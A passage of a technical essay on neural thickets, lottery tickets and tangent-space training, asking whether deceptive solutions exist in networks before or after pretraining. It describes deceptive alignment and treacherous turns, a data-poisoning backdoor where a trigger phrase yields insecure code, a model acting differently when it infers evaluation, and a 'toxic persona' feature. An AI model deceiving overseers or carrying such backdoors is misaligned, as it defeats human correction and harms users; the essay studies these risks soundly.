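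They also tried a plain vote among 50 random samples from the original model, with no selection, and a single model whose weights are the average of the selected copies' weights. These are the results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct (MBPP is a set of programming problems):

| Method | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.6% | 87.5% | 63.3% | 64.3% |
| Vote of noisy copies | 91.7% | 89.8% | 80.7% | 76.1% |
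| Vote with random output scores, weights frozen | 90.7% | 91.9% | 81.3% | 73.2% |
| Vote of random samples, no selection | 92.1% | 89.4% | 77.7% | 74.4% |
| Average of the selected copies' weights | 68.4% | 87.6% | 62.0% | 66.1% |

In a larger comparison that followed Gan and Isola's settings, the frozen model and the noisy copies did not differ significantly on 22 of 28 model-task combinations, and each method was better on three of the other six. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% on Countdown for a vote of random samples from this model. That low score made noise in the weights look much more important than it does in the table.

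Most of the Countdown gain comes from voting. On questions not used for selection, the selected copies averaged 69.7% individually, random copies 69.4% and the original 67.7%. The best single copy beat the original by 11 points on the selection examples but by only 2.4 on new questions. On this task, then, the selected copies were hardly better than random ones. Selection did help weaker models, whose random copies were often too poor for voting to compensate.

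The copies still differ from one another, since each is right about 70% of the time but the 50 together reach 92%. Averaging their weights works badly simply because the selected noise vectors are almost perpendicular. Their average is only about a seventh as long as each one, so the averaged model is nearly the original again.

Why should noise in the weights act like noise in the output scores? For small noise, the scores $\ell$ change almost in proportion to it:

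$$\ell(\theta + \sigma\epsilon) \approx \ell(\theta) + \sigma J \epsilon$$

where $J$ lists how fast each score changes as each weight changes. At the noise level of the experiments, this approximation reproduced 89.7% of the cases in which noise changed the model's next word. At six times that level, it reproduced only 25.3%.

Dufour and colleagues show that the voting gains are not evidence of useful structure near the pretrained weights, but they do not rule it out. The largest language model they tested has 7 billion weights, and thickets may be less dense at that size than in the 32-billion-weight model.

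In *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, Lžičař tested whether a search can find the experts through a few directions in weight space. The searches, run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown, combined at most eight fixed noise directions instead of drawing fresh noise for every copy. With the same number of test runs, they beat the ordinary search in two evaluation windows and lost to it in two others. The outcome also depended on how the experiment selected the winner. Lžičař concludes that there is no evidence that the rewards pick out a unique core of directions. A neighborhood with redundancy, where many different directions work about equally well, would also give this result.

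### Nearby solutions and active solutions

A solution can be nearby, meaning a small change to the weights would produce a model that uses it, or active, meaning the model already uses it with its current weights. *Neural Thickets* is about nearby solutions. Each specialist is a separate setting of all the weights, and its behavior appears only after the noise is added.

A model with one weight shows why the difference matters. Take $f(x) = wx$ with $w = 1$, and two copies with slightly different weights that compute $0.9x$ and $1.1x$. The first copy is the expert on data where the correct output for $x = 10$ is 9, and the second is the expert where it is 11. The original outputs 10, the average of the two. It has only one weight, so it contains no separate specialist that could be removed, even though we could describe it as an ensemble of specialists.

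The same holds approximately for a large model as long as the small-noise formula applies. Adding a noise vector and subtracting it change the scores by equal and opposite amounts, so the original is close to the average of the two copies. This would be true of any model whose output varies smoothly with its weights, so it cannot be a sign of competing hypotheses inside a model. Gan and Isola suggest thinking of pretrained weights as a distribution over models. This is useful for planning a search, but the researcher determines the distribution by choosing the size of the noise.

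The 50 voting copies resemble a Bayesian mixture, as other ensembles do. Their shares of the vote even roughly follow success, since each copy that does well on the 200 examples gets one vote in 50 and the rest get none. But this mixture requires running 50 models. Gan and Isola also trained a single model on the answers of the selected copies. For a 1.5-billion-weight model, it reached 74.9% on GSM8K, against 76.4% for the vote and 58.8% for the original. In July 2026, MIT's *Iterative RandOpt* repeated this process in a loop, adding noise to each new model to start the next round, and reported 92.9% on GSM8K after four rounds. These models learned the combined answers of the copies, which they could do without keeping the copies as separate parts.

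To find out whether nearby specialists are also active, researchers would have to intervene in the original model without changing its weights:

1. Choose two noisy copies, A and B, that differ on one set of questions, and confirm on a second set that they still differ, by more than two randomly chosen copies do.
2. Find the internal signals in the original model through which A's noise and B's noise change the answer.
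3. On questions where A and B disagree, block A's signals in the original model, then restore them and block B's.
4. Repeat the test with randomly chosen signals of the same strength.

If solutions A and B are both active in the original model, blocking A's signals should move the model's answers toward B's and leave intact the skills that B depends on, and blocking B's should do the reverse. If A and B are only nearby in parameter space, the original model has one mechanism that the noise changes in different ways, so blocking either set of signals should have no specific effect or damage both solutions. To test whether a solution has more influence on the answers when it is more successful, the researchers could add worked examples to the prompt that A gets right and B gets wrong. Blocking A's signals should then have a larger effect.

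The tools for this partly exist. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) intervenes on seven unmodified language models with up to 7.6 billion weights. It takes two prompts that call for different answers, swaps the signals of chosen attention heads between them, and searches for small sets of heads whose swap changes the answer. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, look for a set of directions in weight space, a few of which are enough to reconstruct the gradient for any one input. Those directions could be candidates for the second step. But a gradient describes the effect of a small change, so the blocking experiment would still be necessary.

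The curve-continuing model would be a good place to start, because the researcher knows every type of curve in its training data. A short, gently rising stretch could be the start of a sine wave or part of a straight line. If the model works out both continuations and blends them, blocking the signals for sine waves should straighten its prediction for that stretch without making it less accurate on straight lines.

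## The argument that deceptive solutions are present from the start

Adding noise to a pretrained model can produce a specialist whose solution the original model may never use. Some alignment researchers worry that harmful solutions could be present even before training. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Abram Demski (2021) suggested that some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis imply that an untrained network already contains deceptive circuits.

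The suggestion concerns inner alignment, the problem of making the goal that a trained system pursues match the goal its developers trained it on. Demski uses alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's concept of deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned system has a goal of its own, understands that it is in training, and behaves well so that training won't change that goal. The danger is a "treacherous turn", in which the system stops behaving well at an opportune moment.

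### Two training regimes that look the same

The argument has four steps:

1. Call the real training regime T.
2. A clever enough designer could construct another regime, T′, that makes the network behave the same, or nearly the same, on T's examples but harmfully on some other inputs.
3. If training works by finding lottery tickets, the ticket that lets T′ succeed is already in the network when training on T begins.
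4. That ticket does well on T, so nothing in T counts against it. Training on T may therefore find it, and the network would then behave as though it had trained on T′.

Regimes like T′ exist. Readers of the essay pointed to data poisoning, in which an attacker slips examples into a training set. If T trains a model to write secure code, the attacker could add examples in which the prompt contains an unusual phrase and the code has a security hole. The trained model can still write secure code for every prompt in T, so a test on those prompts would not reveal the problem.

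Demski first made the argument as an objection to a strong version of the lottery ticket hypothesis, because the conclusion seemed silly. The existence of T′ alone did not seem enough reason to expect training on T to produce a treacherous turn. By the time of the essay, Demski was less sure of this objection.

### A safety plan that needs a harmless start

If the argument is right, it undermines plans that rely on a "basin of corrigibility". A corrigible system lets people correct it. The hope is that a system that starts close enough to corrigible will stay that way through training, like a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. Such a plan needs a starting point inside the bowl and a training method that keeps the system there. Demski observes that most proposals concentrate on the training method and may assume that a random network won't be actively deceptive.

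In the comments, Demski put the problem in terms of an "ensemble learning hypothesis", which holds that a big neural network is basically a large ensemble of hypotheses and that learning sorts through them to find a good one. A network that could learn either honest or deceptive behavior would then have to represent both at initialization, so a training method that works only while no deception is present would fail from the start. Demski called this version of the argument "a bit sloppy".

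One commenter replied that a weak tendency to deceive might not matter. Deception helps a system only if the system is reasonably good at it, so gradient descent might remove the tendency before it became useful. Demski agreed that this depends on the training method, but held that anyone who proposes a basin has to address the starting point.

Suppose we read the ensemble learning hypothesis as a Bayesian mixture in which a deceptive hypothesis starts with a millionth of the weight of an honest one. If both predict the training data equally well, the ratio stays at one to a million however long training lasts. If the deceptive hypothesis instead gave each correct answer 1.01 times the probability that the honest one did, it would overtake the honest one after 1,389 examples. So the danger depends on whether the deceptive hypothesis performs better on T or starts with a large share.

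Some research does describe networks as ensembles of tickets, but these tickets are noisy versions of one solution rather than competing solutions. A summary from IAIFI, an American research institute for AI and fundamental physics, describes work that explains why larger networks perform better by treating them as averages over many tickets. Averaging reduces the tickets' separate errors, just as the average of four independent measurements has half the typical error of one. Nobody had yet tested the idea on large language models when IAIFI wrote the summary.

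### Whether T′ finds the deception or creates it

Another commenter offered two objections to the T′ argument. The first is that benign tickets might outnumber the deceptive one, so the network as a whole would behave well. Demski accepted this as a possible answer if the mathematics works out.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another alignment writer, expected the opposite. As Kokotajlo sees it, training discards every ticket that scores less than perfectly and picks one of the rest at random. So if more deceptive agents than aligned ones score perfectly, we should expect a deceptive one.

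Counting alone cannot settle this. Suppose a network has learned its training data and then faces 20 new yes-or-no questions. There are 1,048,576 ways to answer them, all compatible with the training data. If training picked one at random, a network would get all 20 right about once in a million runs and usually get about half right. Trained networks do far better, so the candidates cannot all be equally likely. Any count of deceptive candidates must also be weighted by how likely training is to pick each one. That weighting need not favor honest candidates, since a deceptive agent might also answer all 20 questions correctly. Martinelli and colleagues found a similar problem with counting tickets, because the outcomes of different subnetworks are not independent.

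The commenter also objected that T′ may create the deception. For example, someone could perhaps brainwash you into attacking people whenever you hear a codeword and behaving normally otherwise. In a sense, the "ticket" for this behavior already exists, but it is just you, and the codeword has no effect on you today. Demski replied that this fits the original lottery ticket hypothesis and would ease the concern.

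The pruning experiments support the objection. *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (2021) trained large networks with a method that was stable from the start, and could then rewind their tickets all the way to initialization. It also found support for the view of Evci and colleagues that a ticket relearns the solution it came from. If we pruned a network trained on T′, we might therefore find a ticket at initialization that relearns the harmful behavior. But the mask would come from training on T′, and the ticket would still have to train on T′'s examples. We could not infer from the ticket's existence what the same weights do when the whole network trains on T.

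### Wentworth's candidates

Demski thought that brainwashing was a weaker reply to a different version of the lottery ticket hypothesis, proposed by John Wentworth (johnswentworth). Wentworth doubts that any random network contains a unit that already detects dogs. A unit could plausibly happen to respond to edges, but the number of possible functions grows so fast with their complexity that no network is big enough to start with a unit for most of them. The supermask theorems do not contradict this, because the subnetworks they describe recognize dogs only after the mask disconnects the rest of the network.

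Wentworth illustrates this with a thought experiment. Imagine a network in which several connections join every pair of units, with strengths of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A mask can give any pair almost any strength. Keeping only 1/2 and 1/8, for example, gives 0.625. The right mask can therefore turn this network into any circuit with the same number of units. Before masking, though, the total strength is the same for every pair, so it seems wrong to say the network contains anything useful.

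One reader objected that real networks start with random weights, so some connections already contribute more than others to good subcircuits, and the gradient can pick these out. This is a fair point about individual connections, but having some useful connections at the start doesn't mean that the network already contains a finished solution.

Wentworth therefore looks for the candidates elsewhere. Write $\theta_0$ for the starting weights and $\Delta\theta$ for a change to them. For small changes, the network's output is close to

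$$F(x) = f(x, \theta_0) + \Delta\theta \cdot \frac{df}{d\theta}(x, \theta_0)$$

Each choice of $\Delta\theta$ gives one function $F$, and together these functions form the tangent space. For example, if a network with one weight computes $f(x) = w^2x$ and starts at $w = 1$, its tangent space contains the functions $F(x) = x + 2\Delta w\,x$. If $w$ rises by 0.01, the network computes $1.0201x$ and the approximation gives $1.02x$. If $w$ rises by 1, the network computes $4x$ and the approximation gives $3x$, which is a poor match.

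In Wentworth's proposal, every function in the tangent space is a ticket. Each training example adds one equation that $F$ has to satisfy. When a network has many more weights than examples, many choices of $\Delta\theta$ satisfy all the equations. Training discards the functions that don't satisfy them and in effect picks one of the rest at random. As *exploring the lottery ticket hypothesis* explains, the proposal relies on a 2020 finding by Mingard and colleagues that Bayesian models account for most of how well large networks do on new data. It also relies on evidence that the weights of very large networks change little during training.

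Like the lottery picture, the proposal involves selection, though not of subnetworks. In selection, a set of models is fixed at the start, and training raises the weight of some and lowers the weight of others. In construction, training builds a model piece by piece. Wentworth argues that this distinction is what matters for inner alignment. Solomonoff induction works by selection, so according to the malign-prior argument, its mixture can contain scheming agents before the first observation. Biological evolution works by construction, and it took a long time to produce anything that pursues goals. Developers have some time to look for early signs of deception if training constructs its solutions, but they may have none if it selects them.

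### One setting of the weights that acts as a mixture

In the tangent space, an ordinary trained model can give exactly the same predictions as a Bayesian mixture. For example, the model $F(x) = ax + bx^2$ combines the two functions from the first section. The weights $a$ and $b$ both start at 0, and the only training example is $F(1) = 1$. Any weights with $a + b = 1$ fit it. Gradient descent raises both weights equally, to 0.5, so the trained model outputs 3 at $x = 2$.

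We can treat every pair of weights as a hypothesis and give each weight a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After the example, only pairs with $a + b = 1$ remain, including the pairs for $x$, which predicts 2 at $x = 2$, and $x^2$, which predicts 4. These two pairs have equal probability density, and the average prediction over all the remaining pairs is 3, the same as the trained model's output.

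They match because $F$ is linear in the weights, so averaging the functions gives the same result as averaging the weights and running the model once. With noisy data, the average weights are the ones that minimize

$$\sum_i \big(F(x_i) - y_i\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\,\lVert \Delta\theta \rVert^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $s$ is that of the prior on each weight change. This is ordinary training with a squared loss and a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. The match with the mixture therefore requires a linear model, normally distributed errors and a normal prior centered on the starting weights. With the loss that classifiers normally use, it is only approximate.

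The match also explains a difference from the first section. There, gradient descent and a mixture of just two hypotheses, $x$ and $x^2$, responded differently to an example with the answer 2.6 at $x = 2$. Here every blend of the two is a hypothesis, including $0.7x + 0.3x^2$, so gradient descent and the mixture both settle on that blend.

The trained model does not need a separate part for each hypothesis. We can write the same family of functions as

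$$F(x) = p\,\frac{x + x^2}{\sqrt{2}} + q\,\frac{x - x^2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Training on the example at $x = 1$ changes only $p$, because the second term is zero there. The trained model is again $0.5x + 0.5x^2$, the mixture's average prediction, but all of it depends on the single weight $p$. A researcher could not remove the hypothesis $x$ and leave $x^2$ working, because deleting $p$ removes both.

A random start changes the result. If $a$ starts at 1.2 and $b$ at −0.4, training adds 0.1 to each, and the model outputs 1.4 at $x = 2$. If they start at −0.2 and 0.6, training adds 0.3 to each, and it outputs 3.8. When the starting weights come from the same normal distribution as the prior, the trained models have the same distribution as the mixture's hypotheses. Each run then gives one hypothesis drawn at random, and only the average over many runs gives the mixture's prediction. Wentworth's claim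 that training picks a ticket at random describes this case, in which different runs produce different hypotheses but the hypotheses don't coexist within one network.

In large networks, even this is usually approximate. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that, as a network becomes infinitely wide, its outputs at random initialization follow a Gaussian process, a normal distribution over functions. In this limit, training with small steps becomes regression with a fixed kernel, which measures how much changing the output on one input also changes the output on another. The kernel that describes the random starting functions is the same as the training kernel if only the last layer trains, but generally not if all layers do.

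### What T′ looks like in the small example

We can check Demski's argument in the same model. Let T be the one example at $x = 1$, and let T′ add a harmful example, the answer −10 at $x = 2$. The function that fits both examples is $7x - 6x^2$. It fits T perfectly and was in the tangent space before training, so in this sense the ticket for T′ is present from the start.

Training on T does not find it, though. Training from zero gives an output of 3 at $x = 2$, not −10. With random starting weights, the outputs average 3 with a standard deviation of 1.4, so −10 is more than nine standard deviations away.

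The kernel formula in Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, shows why. After linear training, the change in the model's output is a sum with one term for each training example:

$$F(x) - f(x, \theta_0) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x, x_i)$$

Here $k$ is the kernel and the $\alpha_i$ are numbers set by training. The function learned from T′ has a large term for the harmful example. The function learned from T has no such term because T does not contain that example.

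This answers the claim that training on T can easily find the T′ ticket, at least when the harmful behavior requires a large change to the weights. It is less reassuring when the change is small, because a linear network favors solutions near its starting weights, whether or not they are safe. For example, if the harmful answer at $x = 2$ were 2 instead of −10, the function $x$ would produce it, and in the mixture $x$ has 78% of the weight density of the most probable function.

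Training can also favor nearby solutions in nonlinear networks. Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, analyzed a two-layer network whose hidden units square their inputs. When the network had more units than it needed, a continuous range of weight settings solved the task perfectly. Training consistently reached the solution closest to the random starting weights.

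### How far real networks leave the tangent space

For real networks, Wentworth's proposal depends on whether the linear approximation holds throughout training. Researchers call training "lazy" when it does, and "rich" or "feature learning" when the network's internal representations change to suit the task. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) lists the size of the starting weights, the scale of the output layer and the learning rate among the factors that determine which kind occurs. It also cites work in which networks performed better with rich than with lazy training.

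*Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* quotes Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, who suggested a direct test, which is to find the function with the lowest loss in a random network's tangent space and check whether it is about as good as the result of normal training. For a squared loss, finding that function only requires solving one large system of linear equations.

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, had already run a closely related experiment. They trained image classifiers normally for a while, then switched to linear training in the tangent space around the current weights. Most of their results are for a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and other architectures behaved similarly. After three or four epochs of normal training, linear training outperformed linear training from the initial weights by a factor of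 three. It matched full training only when the switch came after 15% to 45% of the normal schedule.

The region where training would end was also settled in the first two or three epochs, while the tangent space was changing fastest. The random tangent space was therefore not a good set of tickets for these networks. Early training built a better set, and the rest of training could have been selection from that set. This is a simplification, because the tangent space kept changing at a steady rate afterwards.

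Linear mode connectivity gives independent evidence against a fixed tangent space. If the tangent space were fixed, averaging the weights of two trained copies would produce a network that outputs the average of their scores. This network would be an ensemble of the two copies, so it should do about as well as either. But Frankle and colleagues found error barriers between trained copies of every network they tested that was larger than LeNet.

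Theoretical work also supports this. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives the fixed-kernel equations, then objects that under them nothing happening inside the network affects how training proceeds, and concludes, "This cannot be the crux of deep learning." *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) cites work suggesting that transformers can learn features with realistic settings. The word "lazy" may even be misleading for infinitely wide networks, because *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that their hidden layers change as a whole during training, although each unit barely does.

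The argument is also harder to apply to language models. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) notes that theoretical studies of training usually assume many more weights than examples. Large language models have billions of weights or more, but they often learn from trillions of words. A linear model with more equations than weights generally cannot satisfy them all, so there would be no set of perfect tickets to pick from at random. Commenters on *exploring the lottery ticket hypothesis* also doubted that the linear model applies to recent language models, and one cited evidence that it does substantially worse even on plain networks without convolutions or attention.

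Mingard and colleagues' finding may still hold. It concerns which functions trained networks end up computing, and a network could reach a function that has high probability under a Bayesian calculation without staying in its initial tangent space. But if the network builds that function gradually, the calculation does not show that a deceptive function was active at initialization.

### Fine-tuning as selection

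The linear picture is more plausible for fine-tuning, which starts from weights that already work well. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) cites experiments that support the approximation for pretrained language models. It does not always hold, however, so Rahimi Afzal and colleagues add a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the distance from the pretrained weights. For a squared loss, they prove that after training for a time $t$ that distance is at most

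$$2\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)\,\lVert f_{\theta_0}(X) - Y \rVert\,\frac{1 - e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}$$

Here $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ limits how fast the outputs can change with the weights, and the next factor is the pretrained model's error on the new task. Without a penalty, the last factor is $t$. At $t = 10$, a penalty with $\lambda = 1$ lowers it from 10 to about 1. A stronger penalty keeps the model closer to linear but can make the fine-tuned model worse at its task.

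If fine-tuning selects among nearby functions, the pretrained model is the starting point that matters for safety because, unlike a random network, it may have learned to deceive from its training text. Demski's essay made a related point about GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 copies spelling mistakes from its prompt, so it can produce worse text than it is capable of. Demski proposed that if a little fine-tuning made its answers much better, this would be evidence that the model could already give the better answers. On that view, such an improvement would be a reason for caution.

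The grammar experiments of Ahuja and colleagues give the best support for a modest version of Demski's claim. Masks could extract two competing rules from a trained transformer but neither from a random network, so training seems to have produced both. When the training data included extra examples that fit only one rule, masks could no longer extract the other.

Smaller pieces of a solution can be present from the start, such as the frequencies that He and colleagues studied in modular addition and the nearly right patterns in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*. A deceptive agent would need many such parts, including a goal, some understanding of its own training and the ability to plan. Nobody has found all of these together in a randomly initialized network.

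### Later defenses and criticisms

*How likely is deceptive alignment?*, an edited talk, argues that deceptive alignment is the default outcome of training, a stronger conclusion than Demski's. The speaker believes that most of the existential risk from AI comes from deceptive alignment.

Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* takes nearly the opposite view. Wheaton names four properties that a system needs before it can become deceptively aligned, and argues that two of them, long-term goals and situational awareness, are very unlikely to appear in pretraining. Situational awareness means that a model understands what it is and that it is in training. Whether fine-tuning then leads to deception depends on the order in which the properties develop, and Wheaton considers the dangerous orders unlikely. This argument assumes that training builds deceptive agents gradually,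 because if complete ones were present from the start, their properties would not develop in any order.

The claim about situational awareness now looks weaker. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on documents stating that it adds type hints (labels for kinds of data) to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. So training on text can teach a model facts about its own situation and lead it to act on them.

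Marks and colleagues also propose their own selection account. In pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, from its training text. Post-training, the further training that turns the model into an assistant, then selects and refines one of them. Each post-training example is evidence about which character the assistant is. For instance, training a model to write insecure code without being asked can make it say that it wants to harm people because, on this account, the examples give more weight to malicious characters. When the prompts ask for insecure code, the same code is not evidence of malice, and the model's behavior does not change broadly.

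The researchers also found a "toxic persona" feature inside GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that became more active after such training. Strengthening the feature made the model misbehave more, and suppressing it made the model misbehave less. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so the harmful candidate existed before fine-tuning.

This resembles Demski's worry, but applies at the end of pretraining instead of at random initialization. Training can change how much a persona influences the running model, and different personas behave differently. It is less clear whether a persona can be removed on its own, because the model builds personas from shared concepts. For example, one "evil" direction in a model's internal signals breaks down into features for insults, conspiracy theories and psychological manipulation, which the model also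 needs to understand ordinary text.

The personas also depend on the training text, which developers can change. Marks and colleagues report an experiment in which adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining text made the resulting assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. Developers can therefore influence the starting mix of candidates, which would not seem possible if a lottery at random initialization determined it.

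Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. A model might have its own goals and play the assistant only to serve them, or it might run the assistant as a character and have no other goals. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter summary of the same work, adds that models with longer and more intensive post-training may resemble personas less. Post-training could create a harmful goal in such a model even if no character in the pretraining text had that goal.
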